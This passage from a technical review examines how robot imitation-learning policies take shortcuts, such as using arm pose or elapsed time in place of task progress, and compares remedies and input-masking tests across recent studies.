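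After training on the new dataset, one starting pose still produced a strong preference for the right hand. This pose (pose A) comes from a single demonstration in the old dataset with the apple on the right. Pose B is the average starting pose for right-side apples in that dataset. The two are broadly similar, but the fourth and sixth joints of the right arm differ by 1.27 and 1.39 (presumably radians, so more than 70 degrees each). Jung and Park swapped these joint values and counted how often the robot tried to use its right hand when the apple was on the left.

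| Starting pose | Right-arm joints taken from the other pose | Right-hand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 7 of 8 |
| A | Fourth | 3 of 10 |
| A | Fourth and sixth | 0 of 4 |
| A | First and seventh (control) | 9 of 9 |
| B | None | 0 of 12 |
| B | Fourth and sixth | 7 of 7 |
| B | First and seventh (control) | 0 of 12 |

The numbers are small, but the swap changed the robot's choice in both directions. The control is weaker than it looks because the first and seventh joints differed by less than 0.39 between the poses, so swapping them barely changed the arm's posture. It cannot show whether an equally large change in other joints would also have switched the hand.

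In two other policies, swapping four joints, two in each arm, reduced attempts with the wrong hand. In the clearer case, these attempts fell from 11 of 13 to 1 of 9. The reverse swap did not reliably create a preference.

The old link between pose and side does not explain the result, because the new dataset paired every starting pose with both sides. Pose B also comes from right-side demonstrations, yet it did not trigger the right hand. Pose A may resemble a right arm already reaching for an apple. The policy would then be inferring the apple's side from the arm's posture, much as Malili's policies inferred an object's position from the arm's pose.

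The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the joint readings, because changing the arm's pose changes the camera images too. At pose A with the apple on the left, masking the right wrist camera lowered right-hand attempts from 97% to 41%, while masking the left one lowered them only to 88%. Much of the pose's effect may therefore reach the policy through the images, so removing the joint readings alone might not eliminate it.

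### Adding demonstrations near a weak pose

Jung and Park tested each policy from 17 starting poses, with 20 trials per pose. The policy without wrist cameras succeeded in 61.5% of trials on average, but in only 30% from one pose, which came from a demonstration on a real robot. They collected new demonstrations from two similar poses, one on either side of that pose along the main direction in which the starting poses varied. After training on the enlarged dataset, the policy succeeded in 75% of trials from the pose where it had reached 30%.

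Adding real-robot data from seven other tasks was less useful. Average success fell from 61.5% to 40.3%, as the simulated apple demonstrations now made up only 9.4% of the training samples. Raising that share to 45.5% brought the average back to 61.5%, but success from pose A remained at 20%. The robot hesitated between its hands less often, but it reached across with the wrong hand in 58% of cases, up from none.

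## Elapsed time as a substitute for progress

A policy can also choose its next action based on how long the task has been running. If every demonstrator grasps the object after about four seconds and releases it after about nine, a policy that receives the elapsed time as input can predict both actions without using observations of the gripper or the object. The predictions fail as soon as the robot has to wait, because the elapsed time no longer matches its progress on the task.

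A policy can receive elapsed time directly, as a time stamp on each observation, or infer it from past frames, since a longer wait leaves more frames in which nothing moves. The arm's pose is a rough guide to progress when a task follows one fixed sequence of movements, but it does not advance during a pause. A policy that sees only the present therefore tends to get stuck, as Yu's did when it kept holding a block because nothing in its inputs changed. The pose also can't show how many picks the arm has completed, because the arm looks the same before the second pick as before the third. For such tasks, engineers give the policy a memory, which can also let it track elapsed time.

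### How well time predicts progress

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies two counting tasks from RoboMME, a simulated benchmark for robot memory. In PickXtimes, the robot must pick up a cube and put it on a target as many times as the instruction specifies, from one to five, and then press a button. In SwingXtimes, the robot must move a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times and then press a button.

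The number of repetitions completed at each step of a demonstration can often be predicted from the step number alone, using the most common count at that step in other demonstrations. This prediction was right 89% of the time on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common count overall. It was right 92% to 93% of the time on recordings of people steering real robots through three repetitions, but 62% of the time on a broader set of real tasks with a less regular pace.

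Demonstrators work at a steady pace. Within a task, the length of a given stage typically varied by 8% to 13% of its average, and in three datasets of teleoperated demonstrations, fewer than 2% of the recordings contained a pause of two seconds or more. The publishers of these datasets may have removed idle frames, so the raw recordings may be less regular. But policies train on the published versions, where training almost never penalizes a policy for relying on elapsed time.

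Some training methods also use labels that equate progress with elapsed time. *UR-VC* (2026) examines the practice of labelling progress at step $t$ of an episode of length $T$ as $t/T$. If a robot drops an object at step 60 of 100 and only picks it up again at step 80, its labelled progress still rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Pauses that count as work

The main policy in Zhang and An's experiments is built on π0.5 and was the strongest that the benchmark's developers had released. Its memory holds 32 frames, spaced evenly from the start of the episode to the present, each with an encoding of its time step.

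The experimenters interrupted this policy twice per episode with a null event, an interval in which time passes but nothing relevant to the task changes. The robot either paused for five seconds, rolled its wrist back and forth for five seconds, or closed its gripper on the air above the object and returned. In the "visible" condition, the frames of the event entered memory as usual. In the "hidden" condition, the robot did the same thing, but they withheld those frames and stopped the time stamps from advancing.

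| Successes out of 50 | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| No event | 47 | 44 |
| Pauses, visible | 16 | 10 |
| Pauses, hidden | 45 | 47 |
| Wrist fidgets, visible | 16 | 10 |
| Wrist fidgets, hidden | 46 | 45 |
| Grasps at the air, visible | – | 23 |
| Grasps at the air, hidden | – | 47 |

(The air grasp was not a true null event on PickXtimes, where the returning gripper often closed around the cube again.)

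The interruption itself did not cause the failures, because in the hidden condition the arm made the same motions and the policy then finished the task. With visible pauses, the policy pressed the button too early in all 34 failures on PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 on SwingXtimes. Zhang and An call this phantom progress. It resembles the false completions that follow a misleading gripper reading, but here the false evidence comes from memory. On PickXtimes, the policy failed in all 34 episodes that required more than one repetition. It succeeded despite the pauses in all 16 that required only one, because the first chance to press the button was also the right one.

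Two pauses of half a second did little harm (43 and 45 successes), but pauses of 1.5 seconds were enough to cause most of the drop seen with the long pauses (24 and 21). Brief stops at random moments, about seven per episode, were nearly as harmful as the long pauses (20 and 17). A slow planner or a safety system could plausibly cause similar stops on a real robot, but how often this happens is unknown because all the interruptions were scripted and all the tests ran in simulation.

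### Running the clock fast or slow

If the policy uses the time stamps to track progress, changing them should make it miscount. Zhang and An multiplied every stamp in memory by a constant, without interrupting the task or changing the frames. With the clock at 1.5 times normal speed, successes on PickXtimes fell from 47 to 18, and in all 32 failures the robot pressed too early. With the clock at half speed, successes fell to 24, and in 23 of the 26 failures the robot did too many repetitions. On SwingXtimes, the slow clock had a similar effect (20 successes), but the fast clock had a smaller one (37).

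The size of the error also fits a policy that relies on elapsed time. Without interruptions, the policy typically pressed the button at step 279 when it had to do one repetition, 424 for two, 579 for three and 852 for five. If the task calls for three repetitions and two five-second pauses have added 200 steps, the first repetition ends at about step $279 + 200 = 479$, which is too early to press. The second ends at about step $424 + 200 = 624$, past the usual 579, so the policy should stop one repetition short.

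A policy that counted the interruptions as one extra repetition, however long they lasted, would make the same mistake. Pauses of 15 seconds separate the two explanations because they add 600 steps, which puts the clock at 879 after the first repetition, later than the usual time for five. A policy that relies on elapsed time should then press after one repetition, whatever the instruction. In a copy of the policy that Zhang and An trained themselves, 34 of 36 early presses in episodes requiring at least three repetitions came after one repetition. They chose this measure only after their preregistered one gave a partial result, so they fixed it in advance and repeated the test on new episodes, where all 29 presses came after one repetition.

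### Why removing the time stamps is not enough

Removing the time encoding from memory frames did not stop pauses from disrupting a policy's counting. Zhang and An trained two policies that differed only in whether memory frames carried this encoding. Without interruptions, the policy without the encoding counted as well as the other, succeeding 42 and 47 times out of 50 on the two tasks. Its successes fell to 21 and 14 with visible pauses, and returned to 44 and 46 when the pauses were hidden.

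A frame's position in memory also encodes elapsed time. If the memory holds 32 evenly spaced frames from 450 steps of work and 200 steps of pausing, then $32 \times 200/650 \approx 10$ frames, almost a third, show the pauses. The policy never had to interpret such a record in training, where a fuller memory nearly always meant more work done.

In one control, replacing every pause frame with a frame taken just before the first pause changed little (17 and 13 successes), so the content of the pause frames hardly matters. In another, filling the same places in memory with duplicates of working frames, in an episode without pauses, left success at 38 and 48, so the policy can do without the frames that pauses push out. Blocks of identical frames reduced success even when the robot never stopped. Filling two places in memory with them did no harm, filling six caused a few more failures, and filling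 twelve cut success to 24 and 23. Exactly what information the policy extracts from a run of identical frames is still unknown.

The stamps do add information about how long the interruption lasted. When SwingXtimes called for three swings and the robot paused twice for five seconds, the policy without stamps pressed early 14 times, always after two swings. The policy with stamps pressed early 21 times, 19 of them after one swing. The difference was smaller in a second pair of training runs.

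A memory that fills as time passes can also lose information the policy needs. In a RoboMME task that opens with a video of the route to follow, the video shares the memory's 32 places with the robot's own frames. A 15-second pause left the video about 10 places instead of 24, which cut success from 33 to 7. Reserving the video's places restored success to 32, even though the time stamps kept advancing during the pause.

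### Training on pauses, or storing events

Memories that select their contents by other rules fail under different disturbances. One released policy keeps the parts of images whose pixels have changed. Pauses reduced its success on PickXtimes only from 39 to 30, but fidgets, which roll the wrist and so change many pixels, reduced it to 21. Neither disturbance affected a policy whose memory is a written list of completed sub-goals. Two independently developed policies fit this pattern less well. Both add to memory at every step, but pauses cut LTM-π from 50 successes to 7 and SimpleMemVLA only from 50 to 47.

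Zhang and An compared two remedies. The first inserts artificial pauses into the remembered history in the training data and leaves the correct action unchanged. The second, an event index, changes what the memory stores and needs no retraining. It reduces a stretch of the episode to a single frame if the robot has returned to an earlier posture, the scene is unchanged, and the robot has not made or released contact in between. It also drops most frames from any long standstill.

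| Policy | No event (Pick / Swing) | Visible pauses (Pick / Swing) |
|---|---|---|
| Control for the pause training | 32 / 46 | 16 / 11 |
| Trained with many pauses | 24 / 19 | 25 / 10 |
| Trained with few, short pauses | 39 / 48 | 19 / 12 |
| Policy with time stamps | 41 / 48 | 17 / 10 |
| The same policy with the event index | 36 / 48 | 34 / 30 |

After heavy pause training, pauses no longer affected the policy on PickXtimes, but only because it had become bad at counting. Repeated training runs of the same policy differed by up to 12 successes on this task, so the drop from 32 to 24 is weak evidence by itself, but on new episodes successes fell from 45 to 17. The policy had probably relied on elapsed time to count and didn't learn another method. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues added noise to the height reading, their policy could instead use a camera image that showed where the table was,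 which is easier to learn than counting repetitions from 32 still frames.

The event index worked much better, including for movements that leave the world unchanged. On SwingXtimes, it raised success under air grasps from 13 to 43. But its rule for recognising null events closely matches how the experimenters constructed them, and it relies on noise-free signals from the simulator, such as the robot's exact outline in the image. It can also mistake a real repetition for a null event, because in both cases the gripper returns to a cube lying where it lay before. On undisturbed PickXtimes episodes, the index lowered the released policy's success from 139 to 120 out of 150, sometimes because the robot repeated a completed step. It helped little with random brief stops, probably the most realistic of the interruptions, raising success from 20 to 27 on one task and from 17 to 24 on the other.

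### Copying the previous action

Observation histories cause an older problem because they can reveal past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* illustrates it with a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green and accelerates at every step after that. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except one, but it never sets off when it controls the car. This shortcut works only when consecutive actions are similar and the history reveals the last one, as two successive frames usually do. It makes a policy move on too late or not at all, whereas relying on elapsed time makes a policy move on too soon.

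The paper tests for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In six simulated control tasks, the imitators' actions were always easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions tended to score worse.

Dropping the history works poorly because the policies in these tests saw joint positions and needed a second frame to work out speeds. On a two-legged walking task, the average score was 363 with one frame and 592 with two, both far below the expert's 2,428. The proposed remedy keeps both frames and adds a second network, an adversary, which is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features while the policy is trained to make this difficult. Because the previous action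 often helps predict the next one, the adversary also receives the correct next action, so the policy is pushed to discard only information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. Together with a general limit on how much information the features carry, this raised the walking score to 1,296. With images as input, the improvement was not significant, which limits the method's use for visuomotor policies.

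### Histories made of key frames

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang et al., 2026) attributes the problems with using histories to poor coverage in the demonstrations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled operators contain very few of them. A robot that misses a spoonful of sugar twice has a history unlike any in the data, even though the amount of sugar in the cup hasn't changed.

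One of their experiments suggests that better features alone will not solve this. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed in every episode. The researchers trained the policy's image encoder to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which the policy needed to know. The predictions improved on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate dropped from 56% to 19%. Predicting longer action chunks helped. From demonstrations to the policy's own runs, the error in reading the count from its features grew 7.2-fold with 10-step chunks and 2.9-fold with 50-step chunks.

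Their method, BPP, gives the policy the current observation and a few key frames. A vision-language model looks at the wrist camera once a second and answers a question specific to the task, for instance whether a drawer has just come open. If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 otherwise, the key frames are the moments when the answer changes to yes:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{\,t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \ \text{and}\ \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\,\}$$

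Waiting adds nothing to this set as long as the answer stays the same. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared the method on a real two-armed robot with a policy without history, one given evenly spaced past frames, and one also trained to predict its past actions.

| Task | No history | Evenly spaced frames | Predicting past actions | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
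| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs on a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

In the marshmallow task, the policy with evenly spaced frames sometimes made the dropping motion with nothing in its gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. In the mug task, the same policy matched the key-frame policy once it was trained on enough demonstrations, which supports the coverage explanation.

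If Zhang and An's account is right, a memory of this kind should also withstand pauses. The key-frame memory they tested did, with 38 successes before and 39 after. But such a memory needs a reliable detector. Grasps at the air reduced the key-frame memory's successes to 27, compared with 39 when the same grasps were hidden. Sobol Mark and colleagues saw a similar failure on their robot. Their vision-language model occasionally mistook an empty-handed drop for one with an object, and the policy pressed the finish button too early. The model also takes three to five seconds per answer, which is too slow for decisions that come soon after an event.

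### Tasks that need a clock

Time can still be a legitimate input. Many robot controllers run on a phase variable, a number that advances through a movement and determines which part of it comes next. The phase does not have to follow the clock, since an engineer can pause it when the arm falls behind. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes policies that receive the elapsed time and a target completion time taken from earlier successes, so that they learn to work faster.

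Some tasks require the policy to track elapsed time. In one RoboMME task, the robot hovers over a button and must press it at the right moment. Zhang and An found that stretching or shrinking the time stamps cut success on this task from 24 to 6 or 5. In a task from another benchmark, the robot must move an object while a timer light is in a certain window. Zhang and An's policy succeeded in all 50 episodes, but when they hid a pause from its memory, it was late in all 50 because that time had still passed in the task.

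Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, give the example of brewing tea. The scene barely changes while the tea steeps, yet at some point the robot has to lift the infuser. Their policy keeps a memory vector $h$ and moves it at each observation towards a new value $\hat{h}$ by an amount that depends on the measured interval $\Delta_n$ since the last one:

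$$h_n = k_n h_{n-1} + (1 - k_n)\,\hat{h}_n, \qquad k_n = e^{-\Delta_n/\tau_n}$$

The network computes $\hat{h}_n$ and the time constant $\tau_n$ from the observation and the previous memory. Suppose one entry of $h$ starts at 1 when the gripper touches a button and decays towards 0 with $\tau = 5$ seconds. After 3 seconds its value is $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$, whether the robot has made 30 observations or 15.

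One of their simulated tasks requires holding a button down for 3 to 3.5 seconds. A version built on Diffusion Policy and trained at ten observations per second succeeded 95% of the time at five per second. When the experimenters kept reporting 0.1-second intervals, as in training, success fell to 0.7%. Halving or doubling the reported intervals made the robot act late or early, much as in Zhang and An's experiment, but this task requires the policy to use elapsed time. In another task, where the robot must cross a passage six to nine seconds after a signal, the memory tracked the time since that signal. A linear readout of the memory estimated it with an average error of 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for an estimate based only on the time since the start of the episode.

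Timing also matters when objects move, because the same shift between two images means a different speed if they were taken 200 milliseconds apart instead of 20. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) gives the policy the time of each observation and the time at which each action will take effect. On a simulated conveyor belt, this raised success from 73% to 82% under normal timing. With computing delays of up to 200 milliseconds, the policy succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. Some of that gain comes from varying the timing during training, which also helped the ordinary policy, though much less. All times are measured from the moment actions are requested, so the timestamps do not show how long the episode has lasted unless the observation history reaches back to its start.

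A plain episode clock is the use of time closest to the shortcut. *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2025) adds an encoding of the time step to the features of a frozen image network, because the network can produce almost the same features for frames that call for different actions, such as when the gripper is descending towards a block and when it is rising with it. Across ten simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each, the clock improved average success for most of the 14 image networks tested.

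Tsagkas and colleagues argue that the gain does not come from the timing of the demonstrations, because their scripted expert did not reach each stage at the same moment every time. But varied timing doesn't necessarily prevent a policy from using elapsed time to predict progress. PickXtimes demonstrations also varied in pace and number of repetitions, and elapsed time still predicted progress in 89% of cases. An episode clock keeps running when a grasp fails or the robot has to wait, so a test with pauses would show how much of the gain remains when time and progress no longer match. Tsagkas and colleagues expect problems in long tasks with several stages, and suggest having a high-level planner reset the clock whenever the robot completes a stage.

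## How to test which inputs a policy uses

Pauses made Zhang and An's policy miscount, but that alone did not show that the policy was using elapsed time. They established that it was by hiding the pauses from its memory and changing the time stamps. Similar tests exist for the joint state and the cameras. Each test measures something different, and it is easy to mistake a result from one for evidence about what another measures.

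| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new policy without the input | Does the task need it? | What a policy that has the input relies on |
| Mask the input in a trained policy | Does this policy depend on it? | Whether a retrained policy could do without it |
| Make two inputs disagree | Which one does the action follow? | How much each matters when they agree |
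| Change one variable by a known amount | How strongly does the action respond? | Whether the robot still completes the task |
| Read the attention weights | Where does the model look? | Whether the action would change if it looked elsewhere |

### What each test measures

Retraining a policy without the state often shows that the state is hardly needed for a benchmark. *AimBot* (2025), which tests an extra visual cue for robot policies, reports that plain π0 averaged 94.2% on LIBERO when trained with the state and 92.8% without it. In the comparison by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, the policy without the state did better by a similarly small margin.

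An extra input gives a retrained policy more places in its network for computation, as well as any new information. Zhao, Chen and colleagues controlled for this when they tested a history of eight past states by training a second policy with copies of the current state in all eight places.

They also masked the state in trained policies, at 180 recorded moments, keeping the image, instruction and random noise the same. If $\hat{a}$ is the action predicted with the true state, $\hat{a}_{\text{off}}$ the action without it and $a^*$ the demonstrator's action, they compared two differences:

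$$c = \hat{a} - \hat{a}_{\text{off}}, \qquad r = a^* - \hat{a}_{\text{off}}$$

The vector $c$ is the change that the state makes to the action, and $r$ is the change needed to match the demonstrator's action. The cosine between them is 1 if the state moves the action straight towards the demonstrator's and 0 if it moves the action at a right angle to that direction. The cosine was 0.25 when a single state entered through the vision-language model and 0.08 when it went directly to the action expert. The state changed the action in both designs, but much of the change was not towards the demonstrator's action.

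Li and colleagues closed the gripper early to test how the policy acts when the state conflicts with the images. Malili's measurement of $\alpha$ and Zhang and An's rescaling of time stamps each change one variable by a known amount. The policy swap by Lu and colleagues shows the phase of the task in which the problem occurs, which none of the other tests does on its own.

### What a zero stands for

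Masking requires a replacement value, and zero is the usual choice. Its meaning depends on where in the processing it enters.

Suppose a joint angle ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 radians in the demonstrations, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Many policies normalize such a reading by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If an experimenter sets the raw reading to zero, the network receives $(0 - 1.5)/0.2 = -7.5$, which is far outside the range seen in training, and the arm may be unable to reach that angle. If the experimenter inserts the zero after normalization, it represents the mean of 1.5 radians, which is within the training range but usually differs from the arm's actual angle.

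Other kinds of normalization give zero other meanings. *HuGe* (2026), which describes a policy for humanoid robots, clips each reading $s$ to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles, $\ell$ and $u$, and scales the result to run from −1 to 1:

$$\hat{s} = 2\,\frac{\text{clip}(s, \ell, u) - \ell}{u - \ell} - 1$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If the range runs from $\ell = 1.2$ to $u = 2.0$ radians, a raw zero becomes −1, the same as an angle of 1.2 radians. A zero after scaling stands for 1.6 radians, which is the midpoint of the range, not the mean. HuGe records each hand as 0 for open or 1 for closed. These values become −1 and 1 after scaling, so a scaled zero matches neither. In the data of Lu and colleagues, a raw gripper reading of zero means fully closed, so masking with that value could make a policy behave as if it had just grasped something.

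Setting every joint to its mean does not solve the problem either, since the means together may describe a pose that no demonstration contains. A constant is harmless only if the policy was trained with it, like the constant zero that Alvarez and colleagues used in place of a relative state. Otherwise, success may drop because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the policy relied on the missing information. One way to tell these causes apart is to remove the same information in several ways and compare the results.

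### Black and frozen cameras

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) combined retraining with masking. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, each once with the state and once without it, and then disturbed one camera at a time. The state consisted of the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of its two fingers. Some faults turned the image black, which removed information. Others froze the image at the moment the fault began, so it soon contradicted the other inputs.

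The table gives success rates for faults that lasted from the start of the episode, with 450 episodes per cell.

| Policy | No fault | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with state | 93.1% | 28.9% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without state | 94.4% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with state | 98.7% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without state | 97.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

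With working cameras, the state made almost no difference, so anyone who ran only a retraining test would have concluded that it was unnecessary. The state added 11 to 20 points when a camera's image was black and at most 6 when it was frozen. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

With frozen images, the policies almost never finished the task, but a test that compared only their early commands would have found nothing wrong. During the first 20 steps, the robot moved in almost exactly the same direction as with working cameras (median cosine 0.99 to 1.00). By steps 50 to 79, with the wrist camera frozen, the cosine was between −0.10 and 0.13, so the two directions were nearly unrelated.

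### Faults after the gripper has closed

In a second set of trials, on LIBERO's spatial tasks, the fault began shortly after the gripper closed. Suh and colleagues also counted drops, in which a lifted object slipped from the fingers and fell more than 5 cm within 0.1 seconds. Each cell covers 150 episodes.

| Model and fault | Success with state | Success without | Drops with state | Drops without |
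|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 95.3% | 96.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| π0.5, scene black | 66.0% | 27.3% | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| π0.5, scene frozen | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| π0.5, wrist black | 77.3% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 28.7% |
| π0.5, wrist frozen | 69.3% | 42.7% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| GR00T, none | 98.0% | 94.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GR00T, scene black | 72.7% | 65.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| GR00T, scene frozen | 9.3% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
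| GR00T, wrist black | 58.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 42.7% |
| GR00T, wrist frozen | 26.0% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

The state helped most when the wrist camera went black while the robot was holding something. The finger readings still showed a closed gripper, which probably kept the policy from opening it and dropping the object. In another test that supports this, Suh and colleagues blacked out both cameras at recorded moments. π0.5's gripper commands stayed close to normal with the state but changed substantially without it. The same finger readings can also lead a robot to carry on with an empty gripper.

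Freezing the scene camera's image gave the opposite result. The policies failed more than 90% of the time, with or without the state, even though the state gave the arm's correct position, the wrist camera worked, and the frozen image usually still showed where the object had to go. They did far better when the scene image was black, although a black image gave them less information. The outdated image evidently outweighed the correct state, so the state does not always dominate vision.

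Success rates also don't show what the robot does when it fails. When π0.5 had the state as an input, the robot displaced some other object in 5% of episodes with the wrist camera black from the start and 43% with it frozen. It pressed with more than 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps in none of the episodes with the black camera and 36% of those with the frozen one. Without the state, the robot displaced other objects slightly less often with the frozen camera, in 37% of episodes, so having the state did not make every failure safer.

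### The real robot

Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations and ran ten trials per condition. The policy with state input succeeded in all ten trials when the cameras worked. It succeeded in nine with the scene camera black and five with it frozen, but in none with the wrist camera black or frozen. The policy without state input failed every trial with the scene camera black or frozen.

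The contrast is sharper than in simulation, perhaps because this policy's actions were absolute joint positions, which a view from the wrist barely constrains. Without the state, the policy had to infer these positions mainly from the scene camera.

In two of the nine successes with the scene camera blacked out, the robot touched something it should not have. With the wrist camera blacked out, giving the policy the state produced no successes but kept the arm further from its joint limits. The median closest approach to a limit was 0.167 radians with the state and 0.007 without it.

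### Hiding only the robot or only the objects

A black image hides the whole scene at once. To find out which visual information the state can replace, Suh and colleagues removed either the robot or the objects from one camera's image in simulation. The physics stayed the same, and the other camera still showed the full scene. With nothing hidden, every policy succeeded in 93% to 99% of episodes.

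| Hidden from the start | π0.5 with state | π0.5 without | GR00T with state | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, scene camera | 50.7% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Robot, wrist camera | 49.3% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Objects, scene camera | 42.0% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Objects, wrist camera | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As in the pen example, the state includes the gripper's position but not the target's. The state could partly replace an image of the robot, but it did not raise success when the objects disappeared from the wrist view.

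GR00T's results with the objects missing from the scene view fit this pattern less well, because the state added 25 points. LIBERO's layouts vary little, so the arm's pose and a remembered layout may have been enough to bring the gripper close to the objects, where the wrist camera still showed them.

The near-zero results in the bottom row also overstate how much the policies needed that information. Blacking out the whole wrist camera removes more than hiding the objects does, yet on the same group of tasks, π0.5 with the state still succeeded 21% of the time and GR00T 8%. When only the objects are hidden, the wrist camera shows a believable view of an empty table with nothing to grasp. That view contradicts the scene camera, so the test partly measures how the policies handle conflicting inputs.

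### How much of the damage comes from the black picture

Suh and colleagues also replaced the policy's internal features for each black image with averages from normal training images, computed separately for each camera and image position. The policy still had no current view from that camera, but with π0.5's scene camera black from the start, success rose from 34 to 97 out of 150. Well over half of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar black picture rather than the missing information.

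The average is not always a neutral replacement. It lowered GR00T's success when the scene camera was black, and it lowered π0.5's success from 115 to 76 when the wrist camera went black around the time of a grasp. Perhaps the policy treated the average as a real view. Replacing a frozen scene image with the average around the same time raised π0.5's success from 11 to 115, which confirms that the frozen image had caused most of those failures.

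Training with black images changed the results even more. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples, success without that camera rose from 22% to 94%. The tasks did not need the scene camera, although the original policy depended on it. Blacking out the wrist camera in the same way raised success without it from 21% to 73% for π0.5 and from 8% to 93% for GR00T. Versions without the state reached 53% and 79%, respectively.

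The state is a useful substitute for a lost wrist camera, but most of the recovery came from learning to use the scene camera, which still showed the objects. Masking inputs to a policy that was never trained with a missing camera greatly underestimated how much the other inputs could help. Even after training with missing cameras, π0.5 still succeeded only 30% of the time with a frozen wrist camera when it had the state, and never without the state.

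### Cameras that disagree

Suh and colleagues tested which camera the policies follow by giving them mismatched images and recording the predicted actions without executing them. In one version, one camera showed the current scene and the other showed the scene ten frames earlier. They then checked whether the predicted action was closer to the policy's prediction from two current images or from two old ones. For π0.5 with state input, the action was closer to the prediction that matched the wrist camera's timing in 77% of cases early in an episode, but in only 39% while the robot was carrying an object. A single masking result averaged over the whole task would not show this change.

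In the other version, one camera showed the target object 3 cm away from its original position. Let $u_0$ be the predicted movement when both cameras show the original position, $u_1$ the movement when both show the shifted one, and $u_c$ the movement when only camera $c$ does. The score is the part of the full response that camera $c$ produces alone:

$$P_c = \frac{(u_c - u_0)\cdot(u_1 - u_0)}{\lVert u_1 - u_0 \rVert^2}$$

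If the command moves 10 mm to the left when both cameras show the shift and 9 mm to the left when only the wrist camera shows it, the wrist camera scores 0.9. With the gripper within 6 cm of the target, the median scores for π0.5 with the state were 0.87 for the wrist camera and 0.03 for the scene camera. At 24 to 40 cm, they were 0.61 and 0.38. This reliance on the wrist camera explains why removing objects from its view was so harmful. The scores exclude moments when the policy responded only weakly to the shift in both cameras, so they measure how the response divides between the cameras, not how often the policy responds.

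### Attention and region masks

In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. They are easy to display as a heat map over the camera image, but a region can have high attention weights without affecting the action. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) checked this by covering regions of the image and rerunning the policies. It compared π0.5 with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that outputs actions as a sequence of tokens, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous actions.

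On long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 and OpenVLA both directed about 60% of their image attention at the robot and the relevant objects. OpenVLA's most attended patch was in this region 96% of the time, and π0.5's was 63% of the time. OpenVLA might therefore seem to rely more on what it looks at, but masking tests this more specifically. The table lists the percentage points of success each policy lost under masking, averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

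| Covered region and filling | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Target, black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| Target, mosaic | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Gripper, background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper, black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Background, black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Background, mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The target mattered most to π0.5, while OpenVLA failed almost completely when the robot disappeared. The heat maps had not revealed this difference.

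The fill colour mattered as much as the region it covered. Filling with the background colour makes the gripper vanish, whereas black leaves its silhouette. A test with only black would have suggested that π0.5 hardly needs to see the gripper. Together, the two results suggest that π0.5 needs the gripper's position but not its appearance. This version of π0.5 did not receive the robot's state, so it could get the gripper's position only from the images. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 3 points when the gripper vanished, possibly because that design normally takes the state as an input, although it also produces actions differently.

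Shi and colleagues also blocked attention inside the network, which tests a connection without altering the image. When they stopped π0.5's action tokens from attending to the image tokens, average success fell from 97% to 1%. Blocking attention to the instruction tokens instead lowered it by about one percentage point.

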